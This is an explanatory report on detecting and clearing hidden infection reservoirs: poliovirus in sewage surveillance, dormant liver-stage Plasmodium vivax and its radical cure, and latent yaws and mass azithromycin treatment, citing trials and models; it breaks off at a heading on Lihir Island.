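Sequencing can date a virus only after it has been found. For vaccine-derived viruses, the starting point is the vaccine strain, whose sequence laboratories already know. They classify a type 2 virus as vaccine-derived when it has at least six changes in VP1, and a type 1 virus when it has about ten or more. Sequencing can also help distinguish an outbreak from a single long-term shedder. In an outbreak, related viruses appear in several places, whereas a virus that stays in one person tends to collect mutations that aren't found elsewhere.

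### Israel, 2013–2014

Israel had its last polio cases from wild virus in 1988 and began monthly sewage sampling the next year. In 2005 it stopped using OPV and relied on IPV alone. By 2013 many of its young children were protected against paralysis but had little gut immunity.

*Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population* (Yaari, Kaliner and colleagues, 2016) reports that on 28 May 2013 a laboratory found wild type 1 poliovirus in sewage from Rahat, a Bedouin town in southern Israel. The sample dated from 9 April. Researchers then checked earlier samples and found the virus in one from 6 February, so it had been present undetected for almost four months. It was most closely related to viruses found in Egypt at the end of 2012.

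Health authorities switched from monthly to weekly collection and added sampling sites until the sites covered as much as 80% of the population. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* (Tur-Sinai, Gur-Arie and colleagues, 2019) reports that 87 of 220 samples taken between early February and 1 September contained the virus. Most of the sites that stayed positive were in Bedouin areas in the south, but some samples from central and northern Israel were positive too.

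Health workers tested the stool of people without polio symptoms for the virus. In July 2013, 51 of 895 samples (5.7%) from Bedouin children under 10 were positive. None of the 203 samples from older people was positive, probably because they had received OPV as children. The virus may have concentrated among the Bedouin because it reached them first and because they have large households with many young children. By early June, 93% of the Bedouin population had had at least two doses of IPV, so poor vaccination was not the cause.

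The government first offered IPV to anyone who had missed it, which raised that figure to 97%. This reduced the risk of paralysis but could do little to stop transmission. On 5 August the government began giving oral drops to all children under 10 in the south, and two weeks later it extended the campaign to the whole country. In the Bedouin population, 90% of the targeted children took a first dose. A second round from 7 October reached 53%.

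Parents had to decide whether to give their children drops that would mainly protect other people, since most of the children already had good protection against paralysis. Uptake was 92% among Arab children and 59% among Jewish children, and Tur-Sinai and colleagues found that it was lowest in the richest municipalities, at 40 to 50%. Despite this uneven uptake, the virus died out. In a second stool survey among Bedouin children, which began in September 2013, only 23 of 2,609 samples were positive. The last positive stool sample came on 19 February 2014 and the last positive sewage sample on 3 April. WHO confirmed Israel's polio-free status in late April 2015, after a year without any sign of the virus.

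Nobody was paralysed. Yaari and colleagues fitted a model to the stool surveys and estimated that 42% of Bedouin children under 10, about 25,000, had caught the virus by the end of 2014. If all of them had been fully susceptible, about 125 cases of paralysis would be expected. If only 3% of the infections were in unprotected children, the expected number is about four, and the chance of seeing none is around 2%. The plausible range for the 42% estimate is wide, though, from 22 to 65%. At the lower end, the expected number is two and the chance of none is about 14%. Some children without two doses may also have been partly protected.

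The same strain paralysed 38 people in Syria and Iraq, where war had disrupted vaccination. Even perfect surveillance for acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) would have missed the infections in Israel, because none of them caused paralysis.

The evidence that the outbreak happened is stronger than the evidence that the oral vaccine ended it. The vaccine probably helped, but how much is unclear. In the model, each infected child would infect 1.77 others on average over the year in a fully susceptible population, so IPV alone had not kept the reproduction number below 1. The model estimates that without the campaign, 57% of the children would have caught the virus and the outbreak would have lasted 309 days longer (range 2 to 846). The samples also came largely from children who visited clinics or attended day care.

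### New York and Jerusalem

The first sign of polio in New York in 2022 was a case of paralysis in June, in a young adult from a poorly vaccinated community. The cause was a vaccine-derived type 2 virus that had come from abroad. The United States does not have the routine surveillance for acute flaccid paralysis that countries with recent polio have. Doctors there report acute flaccid myelitis, a more narrowly defined spinal-cord illness, and they found the case through this reporting.

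Type 2 poliovirus paralyzes about 1 in 2,000 of the unprotected people it infects, so a single case gives only a vague idea of the size of an outbreak. The first paralysis could plausibly come after about 100 to 6,000 infections in unprotected people, not counting infections among vaccinated people. Laboratories therefore tested sewage for poliovirus, mostly using samples collected to track covid. *Modeling undetected poliovirus circulation following the 2022 outbreak in the United States* (Kalkowska, Badizadegan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the last positive sample came in February 2023, ten weeks after the previous one, and that sewage sampling covered less than half the population of two affected counties, Sullivan and Orange, because so many homes there use septic systems.

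Related viruses were found in London, where nobody was paralysed, and in Jerusalem. Zuckerman, Bar-Or and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2* that routine sampling found type 2 poliovirus in three separate sewage areas of the Jerusalem region over about 100 days, although Israel was not using a type 2 oral vaccine. Shared mutations showed that the viruses were related, but finding them in three areas over that period made it unlikely that they all came from one person. Israel had no paralysed patient at that stage, but one appeared in February 2023.

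Another outbreak in Israel followed at the end of 2024. An unvaccinated adolescent from Jerusalem went to hospital with limp paralysis, and tests found a type 1 virus close to the vaccine strain. It had only 4 to 7 changes in VP1, too few for it to count as vaccine-derived. Investigators could not find a recently vaccinated person who might have infected the patient, and stool samples from seven close contacts were negative. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that the case was a rare accident of vaccination.

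Zuckerman, Lustig and colleagues (2025), in *Early detection of a circulating pre-vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1 (pre-VDPV1) variant*, compared the patient's virus with those found in sewage, examining 197 samples from 27 sites. Three of the mutations in the patient's virus also appeared in 67 of the sewage viruses, the earliest from October 2024, more than two months before the patient fell ill. By spring 2025 the virus had reached central, southern and northern Israel, and viruses in three samples from the Jerusalem area had enough changes to count as vaccine-derived.

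The three viruses shared only three mutations in VP1, too few to show that they belonged to one outbreak. The team then sequenced the whole genomes and found 20 shared mutations, which made the link clear. One virus also had 17 mutations of its own, and the team suspects that somebody with an immune deficiency had been shedding it for a long time. So a single outbreak seems to have included one paralysed patient, many unseen infections and perhaps one long-term shedder. Contact tests alone would have missed nearly all of this.

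### Polio in late 2026

When the campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year and wild virus was endemic in 125 countries. The authorities declared wild type 2 eradicated in 2015 and wild type 3 in 2019. Wild type 1 has never stopped circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

In 2025 these two countries had 52 cases from wild virus, 21 in Afghanistan and 31 in Pakistan. The total for 2026 is already higher, at 53. Afghanistan had reported 42 cases by late October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), and Pakistan had reported 11 by 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Those 53 cases suggest more than 10,000 infections in unprotected people, plus an unknown number in vaccinated people.

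Afghan officials blame the rise on the return of refugees from Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) points to a Taliban ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, after which vaccinators had to work from mosques and other fixed places. Both may have contributed, but cases in Pakistan have fallen sharply while those in Afghanistan doubled, so importation alone does not easily explain the rise.

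Sewage testing gives a fuller picture than case counts. WHO EMRO's *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026) lists 741 sewage samples with wild virus for 2025, 651 of them from Pakistan. The number of positive samples depends on how many a country takes, so the share that test positive is a better guide to the trend. UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026) reports that, according to an official in October, this share had dropped below 10% in Pakistan. That supports the view that Pakistan's cases fell because there was less virus, not just by chance, though sewage testing can't rule out spread in places without drains.

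Vaccine-derived viruses paralyse more people than the wild virus. The counts in WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) add up to 529 vaccine-derived cases in 2023, 463 in 2024, 245 in 2025 and 95 in 2026 by 28 July. Most of these outbreaks involve type 2, so each case probably represents far more infections than a case of wild type 1.

Poland, Spain, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom also found poliovirus in their sewage in late 2024, though none had any cases. Superinteressante's *Detecção do vírus da poliomielite em esgotos da Europa intriga cientistas* reports that the viruses resembled an African strain but differed between countries. European health officials could not tell whether the virus had arrived once and spread silently or had arrived several times.

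A sewage sample taken in Hamburg in the week of 6 October 2025 contained wild poliovirus, the first such finding in Germany since routine testing began there in 2021. TRT World's *Wild polio found in Hamburg sewage sample* notes that officials couldn't tell where the virus had entered the sewers or whether more than one person was shedding it.

A London sewage sample from 26 March 2026 contained vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus, the tenth time since 2024 that poliovirus had been found in British sewage. Britain's last naturally acquired case was in 1984. Laboratories also found vaccine-derived type 1 in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, in June 2026. Lahariya (2026), in *Poliovirus Which Was Left In Sewage Only A Warning*, argues that people should see this finding as a success for surveillance, because it came before any child was paralysed. That is fair if health workers then find and vaccinate the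 children who lack protection.

Sampling on this scale costs money, and the campaign's funding has fallen. UK Fundraising's *Charity calls for government funding action as poliovirus detected again* (2026) reports that Britain withdrew its support for GPEI a week before the March finding, and that a wider shortfall had already forced GPEI to cut its 2026 budget by 30%. If countries take fewer samples as a result, they will detect less poliovirus even if just as much is circulating.

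## Plasmodium vivax and relapse from the liver

Malaria caused by *Plasmodium vivax* can seem to end with treatment and then return months later, because some of the parasites stay dormant in the liver. In the meantime, the person feels well, can't infect a mosquito, and has no parasites in the blood for a test to find.

*Plasmodium vivax in the Era of the Shrinking P. falciparum Map* (Price, Commons and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 13.7 to 15 million vivax cases in 2017, about four-fifths of them in India, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Sudan. It also reports that after a new drug combination became the standard treatment for all malaria in Papua, Indonesia, total cases fell by more than half, but vivax's share rose from 20% to 52%. The new treatment had done more against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, which has no dormant liver form.

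### From the bite to the liver

An infected mosquito injects sporozoites, the form of the parasite that invades the liver. Most natural bites probably deliver fewer than ten, according to *Determinants of relapse periodicity in Plasmodium vivax malaria* (White, 2011). The sporozoites leave the blood within an hour. Some multiply in liver cells straight away, and about a week later their offspring enter the blood and invade red blood cells. Fever usually begins about two weeks after the bite. Some of the blood parasites develop into gametocytes, the sexual forms that infect the next mosquito.

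The other sporozoites become hypnozoites, which stay in liver cells without multiplying. When a hypnozoite activates, it multiplies and starts a new blood infection.

Researchers suspected a dormant form of the parasite long before anyone saw one. In 1900 Italian scientists sent infected mosquitoes from Rome to London, where the son of the malaria researcher Patrick Manson let them bite him. He fell ill two weeks later, recovered with quinine, and fell ill again after nine months.

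Better evidence came from malaria therapy. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, doctors deliberately infected thousands of patients with malaria to treat neurosyphilis, a fatal brain disease that high fever could sometimes halt. Some patients received infected blood, while others were bitten by infected mosquitoes. Drugs that cleared the parasites from the blood permanently cured the patients infected by blood, but many of those infected by mosquitoes later relapsed. Only the mosquito-borne parasites had passed through the liver. Researchers found parasites in the liver in the late 1940s and identified hypnozoites in 1982.

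### Relapse, recrudescence and reinfection

Vivax malaria can return for three reasons. In a relapse, a hypnozoite has activated. In a recrudescence, some blood parasites have survived treatment and multiplied again. In a reinfection, another infected mosquito has bitten the person.

With falciparum malaria, genetic tests can often distinguish recrudescence from reinfection, because surviving parasites match those in the first blood sample and newly acquired ones usually don't. The tests work badly for vivax, because a relapse may match the first illness if both came from the same bite, but may also come from a hypnozoite left by an earlier bite. In the studies Nicholas White reviews, 48% to 71% of relapses had a different genotype from the first illness.

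Researchers also disagree about whether all apparent relapses come from hypnozoites. Some suspect that parasites can persist in the spleen or bone marrow, where an ordinary blood sample would miss them. Another species, *Plasmodium malariae*, has caused illness up to 20 years after people left malarial areas, although scientists don't think it forms hypnozoites. The malaria therapy results count against persistence outside the liver as the main explanation for vivax relapses. If parasites often persisted there, patients infected through blood should have had late recurrences too. But these results can't rule out occasional recurrences from outside the liver.

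### When relapses happen

In the tropics, the first relapse usually comes about three weeks after treatment with a drug that leaves the body quickly, such as quinine. Others follow every three or four weeks, and the gaps gradually lengthen. With temperate strains, the first relapse comes about 8 to 10 months after the first illness. Sometimes there is no early illness, and the person first falls ill 8 to 10 months after the bite. Later relapses tend to follow at short intervals, as in the tropics.

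The long delay lets the parasite survive winters without mosquitoes. In the early twentieth century, mosquitoes in the Dutch village of Wormerveer infected people mostly between August and October, but cases rose the following spring and early summer. A search for infected people in January would have found very few.

Relapses can fall outside these typical times. Researchers in the United States let a single mosquito infected with a tropical strain bite each of seven volunteers. The volunteers had between one and nine relapses each, and more than a quarter of the relapses came over six months after the bite. The longest gap between two relapses was 397 days.

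Treatment can make relapses harder to notice. Chloroquine, a common malaria drug, stays in the body for weeks and suppresses parasites that emerge from the liver during that time. In a study of 342 children on the Thai border, only 3% had vivax again within 28 days of taking chloroquine, so a four-week trial would have shown a 97% cure rate. By day 63, 63% had had vivax again, some of them from new infections.

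Nicholas White also found that if a share x of patients relapse at least once, about x^n relapse at least n times. If x is 50%, about 6% of patients have four or more relapses, and if x is 80%, about 11% have ten or more. That is close to the 9% who had ten or more among 222 American servicemen who had fought in the South Pacific, where relapse rates were 70 to 80%.

### What might trigger a relapse

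Tropical relapses often come at regular intervals of three or four weeks, which is hard to explain if each bite leaves only a few hypnozoites. One theory is that every hypnozoite has a built-in clock, but a few hypnozoites activating at different times would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

Nicholas White proposes that feverish illness activates hypnozoites. Each bout of malaria would activate some of the remaining hypnozoites, which would then cause the next bout. On his account, people in malarial areas carry hypnozoites from old bites, and other serious illnesses might activate these too.

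His best evidence is that 20 to 50% of patients treated for falciparum malaria in East Asia later develop vivax, after about the same interval as a vivax relapse. Mosquitoes rarely carry both parasites, so few of these patients are likely to have caught both from one mosquito. Of 258 mosquitoes in Asia with falciparum sporozoites, only 17 also had vivax. Relapses in infants also fit his theory. Infants with their first vivax infection have no older hypnozoites, and their relapses usually match the first illness genetically, whereas their mothers' relapses usually don't.

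Researchers have tried to provoke relapses in volunteers with forced marches, simulated altitude and low oxygen, without convincing results. Soldiers who had returned home relapsed on a similar schedule to people living among the mosquitoes, which is evidence against the suggestion that proteins from mosquito bites activate hypnozoites.

Falciparum malaria may also predict vivax malaria without triggering it, because people who are often bitten by mosquitoes are more likely to have both falciparum and many vivax hypnozoites. Price and colleagues report that vivax is most common after falciparum infections that clear slowly. This could mean that more severe illness activates hypnozoites, or just that the patient has little immunity to either parasite.

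If many falciparum patients carry hypnozoites, there is a case for treating them with a drug against hypnozoites, because the drug can prevent relapses whether or not the fever would have caused them.

### The trial in Papua New Guinea

Relapses are hard to count directly when they look like new infections. Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Understanding and Reducing the Plasmodium vivax and Plasmodium ovale Hypnozoite Reservoir*, avoided this problem by removing the hypnozoites from half of a group of children and comparing these children with the rest.

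The researchers randomly assigned 524 children aged about 5 to 10 to two groups. Both groups received chloroquine and artemether-lumefantrine, which clear malaria parasites from the blood. One group also took primaquine, which kills hypnozoites, and the other took a placebo. Staff watched the children take 20 doses over four weeks. The total dose of primaquine was higher than in ordinary treatment, to remove as many hypnozoites as possible.

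The team then followed 504 of the children for 32 weeks. They took blood every two weeks at first, then every four weeks, and tested it for parasite DNA with PCR, which is more sensitive than microscopy. Neither the children nor the researchers knew who had received primaquine.

Vivax returned in 65% of the placebo group and 25.5% of the primaquine group. Because a child can have several vivax infections at once, the team also counted genetically distinct infections. Primaquine reduced the rate of these by 79% in the first three months. New mosquito bites should have been about equally common in both groups, so Robinson and colleagues conclude that relapses caused about four-fifths of the infections. Falciparum infections did not differ significantly between the groups, as one would expect if primaquine killed hypnozoites rather than preventing new infections.

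The most important result for a campaign comes from the 200 children who had no malaria parasites of any species in their blood at the start, even by PCR. Within eight months, vivax appeared in 55% of those on placebo and 18% of those on primaquine. The difference suggests that over a third of the children with negative tests had hypnozoites that would activate during those months. Robinson and colleagues estimate that about as many children had hypnozoites but no parasites in their blood as had vivax in their blood.

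A more sensitive blood test wouldn't find hypnozoites, because they are in the liver. In older experiments, even transfusing half a litre of blood from someone between relapses did not give the recipient vivax.

The four-fifths figure may not apply elsewhere, because the children in the trial lived in an area of intense transmission with strains that relapse quickly. The team registered the trial only in 2014, four years after it ended, because they had thought of it as a study of relapse and not as a test of a treatment. Late registration makes it harder for outsiders to check that the team chose the main outcome in advance.

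Results from other countries are similar, however. *Estimating the Proportion of Plasmodium vivax Recurrences Caused by Relapse* (Commons, Simpson and colleagues, 2020) combined six trials with 4,092 patients in seven countries. Each trial followed patients for a year after treatment with or without primaquine. The paper estimates that relapses caused 85% of recurrences overall, ranging from 66% in Afghanistan and Nepal to 95% in Pakistan. These percentages cover recurrences in people who had already been ill with vivax, whereas Robinson's figure covers all infections in a group of children, most of whom felt well.

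Both calculations assume that primaquine removes every hypnozoite and does nothing else. The true share of relapses is higher if primaquine misses some hypnozoites, and lower if it also prevents recrudescences by killing blood parasites. Commons and colleagues think the effect on blood parasites was small, because the other drugs in the trials worked well against them.

### Counting hypnozoites with a model

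Nobody can count the hypnozoites in a living person, so researchers estimate them from the timing of relapses. Michael White, Karl and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling the contribution of the hypnozoite reservoir to Plasmodium vivax transmission*, assume that a hypnozoite activates at a constant rate α (alpha) and dies at a constant rate μ (mu), whatever the others do. If a person starts with N hypnozoites and gets no new ones, the expected number left after t days is

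N × exp(−(α + μ)t).

Every hypnozoite eventually activates or dies, and the probability that it activates is α/(α + μ). The expected number of relapses is therefore

Nα/(α + μ).

An infection with a South East Asian strain leaves an estimated 8.5 hypnozoites on average, with an estimated activation rate (α) of 1/332 per day and death rate (μ) of 1/425 per day. At these rates, each hypnozoite has a 56% chance of activating before it dies, and the average infection leads to nearly five relapses. These numbers are uncertain because a quick relapse could come from one hypnozoite that activates fast or from many that activate slowly. The calculation therefore relies partly on earlier estimates of how many sporozoites a mosquito injects and how long liver cells live.

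The model reproduces several of the patterns without a trigger or clock. With ten hypnozoites, the next one activates after about 33 days on average, compared with about 166 days when there are two and neither dies first. The gaps therefore lengthen as the number of hypnozoites falls. Relapses can also look more regular than they are, because drugs and existing blood infections hide any that come soon after another. For temperate strains, the model includes a waiting period of about six months before any hypnozoite can activate.

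Not everyone has the average number. The model assumes that an infection leaves exactly k hypnozoites with probability

(1/(N + 1)) × (N/(N + 1))^k,

where N is now the average. With N at 8.5, about 11% of infections leave no hypnozoites, and another 11% leave 20 or more. Those heavy infections account for 36% of all the hypnozoites. The differences between people are larger still if mosquitoes bite some of them far more often than others.

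By the same numbers, if 1,000 people were infected on one day and never again, about 545 would still carry at least one hypnozoite after a year, 145 after two years and 23 after three. The number of carriers falls quickly once new infections stop, but there is no fixed date after which everyone is clear.

Michael White and colleagues argue that campaigns can take advantage of this uneven distribution, because people with the most hypnozoites relapse most often and so are the most likely to visit a clinic. If clinics give every vivax patient primaquine, they will tend to treat the heaviest carriers first. In the model, this greatly reduces transmission even when only 20 or 40% of new blood infections get treatment.

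Waiting for patients to come forward works only if relapses make people ill enough to seek treatment. In Robinson's trial, 230 children had at least one new vivax infection by PCR, but only 28 had a vivax illness with fever. Even if every sick child had gone to a clinic, treatment would have reached only about 12% of the infected children. On the Thai border, by contrast, 85% of the children whose vivax returned after chloroquine had symptoms. The comparison is rough, because the children in the border study had all been ill with vivax when it began. Still, this approach looks much more promising where people have little immunity.

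### Drugs that kill hypnozoites

Radical cure means killing both the blood parasites and the hypnozoites. Most malaria drugs kill only the blood parasites. Primaquine and tafenoquine, which belong to the same chemical family, can also kill hypnozoites.

The usual course of primaquine lasts 14 days, but many patients stop early because they feel well within a few days and nobody watches them take the rest. Price and colleagues cite a review in which low total doses reduced recurrences sevenfold and high doses 33-fold, although the trials differed too much for a precise comparison. Two trials found that seven days of treatment worked about as well as 14 if the total dose was the same. Between 7 and 20% of these patients had vivax again within a year, depending on the site.

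Primaquine can seem to fail in one region because people there carry more hypnozoites. Nicholas White compares 100 patients from a place where 80% relapse with 100 from a place where 20% do. He estimates that the first group carries at least 395 hypnozoites capable of activating and the second about 24. A dose that kills 90% leaves about 40 in the first group and two or three in the second, even though the parasites are equally sensitive to the drug. Genes also affect how well primaquine works, since some people's livers convert little of it into its active form.

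The main danger of both drugs is haemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells. It mostly affects people with G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects these cells from chemical damage. In some malarial areas up to 30% of people have it. Haemolysis ranges from mild to life-threatening, depending on the dose and how much of the enzyme the person has. Guidelines therefore recommend a G6PD test before primaquine, but many clinics have no test. Some give the drug anyway, and others leave patients without radical cure. In Papua New Guinea, guidelines recommended primaquine, but health workers rarely gave it.

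Pregnant women can't take primaquine to prevent relapse, because doctors can't be sure that the fetus has enough of the enzyme G6PD. Vivax in pregnancy can cause miscarriage and stillbirth, so some of the people a relapse could harm most have to go without the drug.

Tafenoquine needs only one dose, so patients can't leave a course unfinished. But it stays in the body much longer than primaquine, so if it starts to destroy red blood cells, the patient can't limit the harm by stopping treatment. Primaquine is considered suitable for people with at least 30% of normal G6PD activity, whereas tafenoquine requires at least 70%. Many women with one normal and one deficient copy of the G6PD gene fall between these limits, and only a test that measures G6PD activity can identify them.

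In the trials that Price and colleagues review, 31 to 41% of patients had vivax again within a year of taking tafenoquine, about the same as after low-dose primaquine. These trials and those of seven-day primaquine took place at different sites, so their recurrence rates don't show which drug is better. At the end of 2024, WHO recommended tafenoquine with chloroquine as an alternative to primaquine in South America.

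### Three ways to treat a village

Suppose that in a village of 1,000 people, 100 have both vivax in their blood and hypnozoites, 100 have only hypnozoites, and 800 have neither. Robinson and colleagues estimate that the first two groups are about equal in size. Suppose also that a campaign reaches 80% of the villagers and that its drug clears the hypnozoites from 75% of the carriers who take it, as they assume for primaquine in their model.

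The campaign could test everyone's blood and treat those who test positive. If the test detects 90% of blood infections, health workers treat 72 people and clear the hypnozoites from 54. That leaves 146 of the original 200 carriers. Even with full coverage, a perfect test and a perfect drug, the campaign would miss the 100 people who had only hypnozoites.

If the campaign instead treated everyone without testing for malaria, it would treat 800 people and clear the hypnozoites from 120, leaving 80 carriers. But 640 of the people treated would have had no vivax infection. If 10% of villagers have G6PD deficiency, about 80 of those treated would be at risk of haemolysis, compared with about seven under the blood-testing plan. Testing for G6PD deficiency first would prevent most of this harm, but excluding everyone with the deficiency would leave 92 carriers instead of 80.

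Antibody tests can't detect hypnozoites, but they can help identify people who were recently infected. Antibody levels rise after a vivax infection and fall over the following months, so high levels suggest an infection within roughly the past nine months. In Michael White's model, just over half of the people infected a year ago still have hypnozoites, so a recent infection is a reasonable sign that someone may be a carrier. The test will misclassify some people, because someone who has already taken primaquine may still have high antibody levels, and someone with a few old hypnozoites may have low ones.

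Suppose an antibody test detects 80% of hypnozoite carriers and wrongly flags 20% of other people, roughly the accuracy developers have reported for detecting recent infection. The table compares the three plans, assuming no one is screened for G6PD deficiency.

| Plan | People treated | Treated people with G6PD deficiency | Carriers cleared | Carriers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat people with a positive blood test | 72 | 7 | 54 | 146 |
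| Treat people with a positive antibody test | 256 | 26 | 96 | 104 |
| Treat everyone | 800 | 80 | 120 | 80 |

On these assumptions, treating only people who test positive for antibodies gives most of the benefit of mass treatment, with about a third as many people treated. Its advantage shrinks where vivax is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 villagers carried hypnozoites, the test would flag about 13 of them and 157 people who weren't carriers.

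The table covers a single round. Some of the remaining carriers will relapse in the following months, and another round of blood tests could then find them, but by then they may have infected mosquitoes.

Robinson and colleagues simulated this longer process in a population of 5,000, with two rounds of treatment six months apart that each reached 80% of people. With drugs against blood parasites only, vivax returned to its old level within six months of the last round, even if health workers treated everyone they reached. Screening with a sensitive test also had little lasting effect, even with a drug against hypnozoites. Mass treatment with primaquine kept the share of people with vivax in their blood below 10% for the 16 months simulated.

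They conclude that mass screening isn't even worth investigating for vivax. That seems too strong, because they modelled two rounds of blood tests, not repeated rounds or antibody tests. The mass treatment they modelled didn't eliminate vivax either. Infection gradually increased again afterwards, so a real campaign would need further rounds or other measures, such as mosquito control.

### Places that have eliminated vivax

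Vivax was once common across Europe and North America but has disappeared from both. Sri Lanka eliminated it more recently, and WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016. Price and colleagues report that in most countries that eliminated malaria, falciparum transmission stopped several years before vivax.

A similar approach has been described in Sri Lanka and Malaysia. As malaria cases fell, health workers had more time for each patient. They could check for side effects and supervise patients until they finished the 14-day course of primaquine.

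Many US soldiers who came back from the Korean War in 1950 relapsed after they got home, so the military began giving all returning troops primaquine for two weeks during the sea voyage. According to Nicholas White, this mass treatment was very effective. It was also unusually easy to organise, since everyone was on a ship and supervisors could watch them take each dose.

A country can also reduce vivax without radical cure, but it takes longer. Mosquito control prevents new infections but does not remove hypnozoites already in people's livers. In Thailand and Brazil, mosquito control reduced falciparum more than vivax. If it keeps R below 1 for several years, the remaining hypnozoites gradually activate or die.

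Relapses make it harder to keep R that low. In Michael White's model, an average infection causes one initial blood infection and nearly five relapses. If all these blood infections are equally likely to infect mosquitoes, relapses cause more than 80% of onward transmission. Preventing every relapse with radical cure would then reduce R from 3 to about 0.5. The actual reduction would be somewhat smaller, because blood infections can overlap and people gain immunity.

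Countries that have eliminated vivax still have to watch for people who bring it back. A traveller can arrive with hypnozoites, test negative at the border and fall ill months later. After the First World War, infected soldiers returned to England from malarial areas, and the following year people began to fall ill with malaria they had caught in England.

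## Latent yaws and the choice between treating cases and treating everyone

Like vivax malaria, yaws can lie dormant in people who look healthy and later make them infectious. Yaws should be easier to eradicate, because a blood test can detect latent infection and one dose of an antibiotic usually cures it. The antibiotic is safe for nearly everyone, so health workers can treat a whole village without the danger that primaquine poses to people with G6PD deficiency. Yet the first campaign against yaws failed in the 1960s, and a second, begun in 2012, is far behind schedule.

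### From open sores to latency

The yaws bacterium, *Treponema pallidum* subspecies *pertenue*, looks identical to the one that causes syphilis. It spreads when broken skin touches an infected person's sore. Most patients are children under 15, who often catch it while playing.

*Modeling Treatment Strategies to Inform Yaws Eradication* (Holmes, Tildesley and colleagues, 2020) gives an average incubation period of 21 days, with a range of 9 to 90. A lump then appears where the bacteria entered, most often on the lower leg. It grows, may open into an ulcer, and lasts three to six months. More sores can follow and persist for over six months.

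These sores heal without treatment, but the bacteria can stay in the body. If they do, the person has latent yaws, feels well and can't infect anyone. Latency can last for life or end at any time with new infectious sores. Dyson, Mooring and colleagues (2019), in *Insights from quantitative and mathematical modelling on the proposed 2030 goals*, report relapses up to ten years later. Nobody knows the usual delay, partly because leaving people with yaws untreated to measure it would be unethical. A rare late stage destroys skin and bone but isn't infectious.

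### What blood tests can show

Laboratories look for two kinds of antibody. A treponemal test usually stays positive for life, so a positive result shows that a person has been infected at some time. A nontreponemal test measures antibodies that rise during infection and fall after treatment. Researchers generally diagnose latent yaws when a person without sores tests positive on both.

Surveys in the Solomon Islands show that the treponemal test alone can make effective mass treatment seem useless. In 2014 health workers gave whole communities azithromycin, an antibiotic that also cures yaws, to eliminate trachoma, an eye disease. *Impact of Community Mass Treatment with Azithromycin for Trachoma Elimination* reports that six months later none of 897 children had active yaws, and 3.6% had blood tests that indicated current infection, down from 21.7% before treatment. But *Prevalence of Active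 and Latent Yaws in the Solomon Islands* found that 18 months after treatment the treponemal test was still positive in 27.5% of children aged 5 to 14, not significantly different from before.

Even two positive tests don't prove that a person is still infected. *Integrated mass drug administration for yaws eradication* (Xu, Yohogu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people treated for latent yaws, in which blood tests showed a cure in 88% after six months and 92% after two years. The others may still have been infected, or their antibodies may have been slow to fall.

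The tests also can't distinguish yaws from syphilis. Surveys therefore usually test only children, although a negative result in an adult still rules out latent yaws. *Re-emergence of yaws after single mass azithromycin treatment followed by targeted treatment* (Mitjà, Godornes and colleagues, 2018) points out that a child in the first days of a highly infectious sore may test negative. A child with latent yaws may also have an ulcer caused by another bacterium and so appear to have active yaws. Researchers can settle such cases by testing a swab from the sore for the DNA of the yaws bacterium.

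Dyson and colleagues say there may be as many as 6 to 10 latent infections for each active case. Figures from Lihir, an island in Papua New Guinea, fit this range. Before mass treatment, about 30% of the island's roughly 6,600 children had positive blood tests without symptoms, or about 2,000 latent infections. Mitjà and colleagues estimated that 238 people had active yaws, or about one for every eight latent infections in children. The true ratio of latent to active cases could be higher, because this estimate leaves out latent infections in adults, or lower, because some of the children who tested positive may already have been cured.

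### The first campaign

From 1952 to 1964, WHO and UNICEF led a campaign of penicillin injections against yaws. According to Abdulai, Agana-Nsiire and colleagues (2018), in *Community-based mass treatment with azithromycin for the elimination of yaws in Ghana*, the plan was to screen at least 90% of the population, treat active cases, latent cases and contacts, and return every 6 to 12 months to look for anyone missed. Estimated cases worldwide fell by about 95%, from 50 million to 2.5 million. In Haiti and Nigeria, one round that reached more than 90% of people reduced infectious cases by about 98% within a year. But by the late 1970s, yaws was increasing again in several countries.

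One explanation is that the teams missed too many latent infections, which later relapsed. In *Mathematical Modeling of Programmatic Requirements for Yaws Eradication*, Marks, Solomon and colleagues (2017) conclude from the campaign's data that treating active cases alone can't stop transmission. Abdulai and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the mass treatment. Many countries failed to include the search for yaws in their ordinary health services, money and political interest ran short, and governments moved the yaws teams to other diseases, including smallpox.

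The 2.5 million remaining cases favour the second explanation, because with that many left, yaws could have returned even if every latent infection had been cured. India's later success also suggests that persistent searching can work. Between 1996 and 2004, health workers there searched for cases every six months and treated them with penicillin, without initial mass treatment. Some latent infections presumably relapsed during those years, but workers were still searching and could find them. In 2016 India became the first country that WHO certified free of yaws.

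Lapsed surveillance can't fully explain why yaws came back, though, because it returned to Lihir while teams were still searching the island every six months. Both explanations are probably right. Latent infections kept producing new cases for years, and in many countries nobody was still looking for them.

### The Morges strategy

In 2012 a trial found that one oral dose of azithromycin worked as well as a penicillin injection. Health workers could now treat yaws without needles, refrigeration or special training. The same year, WHO drew up a new plan named after Morges, the Swiss town where it had held a meeting on yaws.

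The Morges strategy begins with one round of mass treatment, in which health workers offer azithromycin to everyone in a community and aim to reach more than 90%. They then switch to targeted treatment, searching every few months for people with active yaws and treating them along with their households, schoolmates, playmates and close friends. This second stage relies on the assumption that people with latent yaws tend to be close contacts of people with sores.

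Early results were good. In a district of Ghana, Abdulai and colleagues reached 89% of people in one round. A year later, the share of schoolchildren with active yaws had fallen from 5.7% to 0.6%, and the share with two positive blood tests from 10.9% to 2.2%. However, the surveys covered only children at school, and fewer than half of the children in the area attended. The follow-up was also short, since yaws can relapse after ten years.

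### Lihir Island

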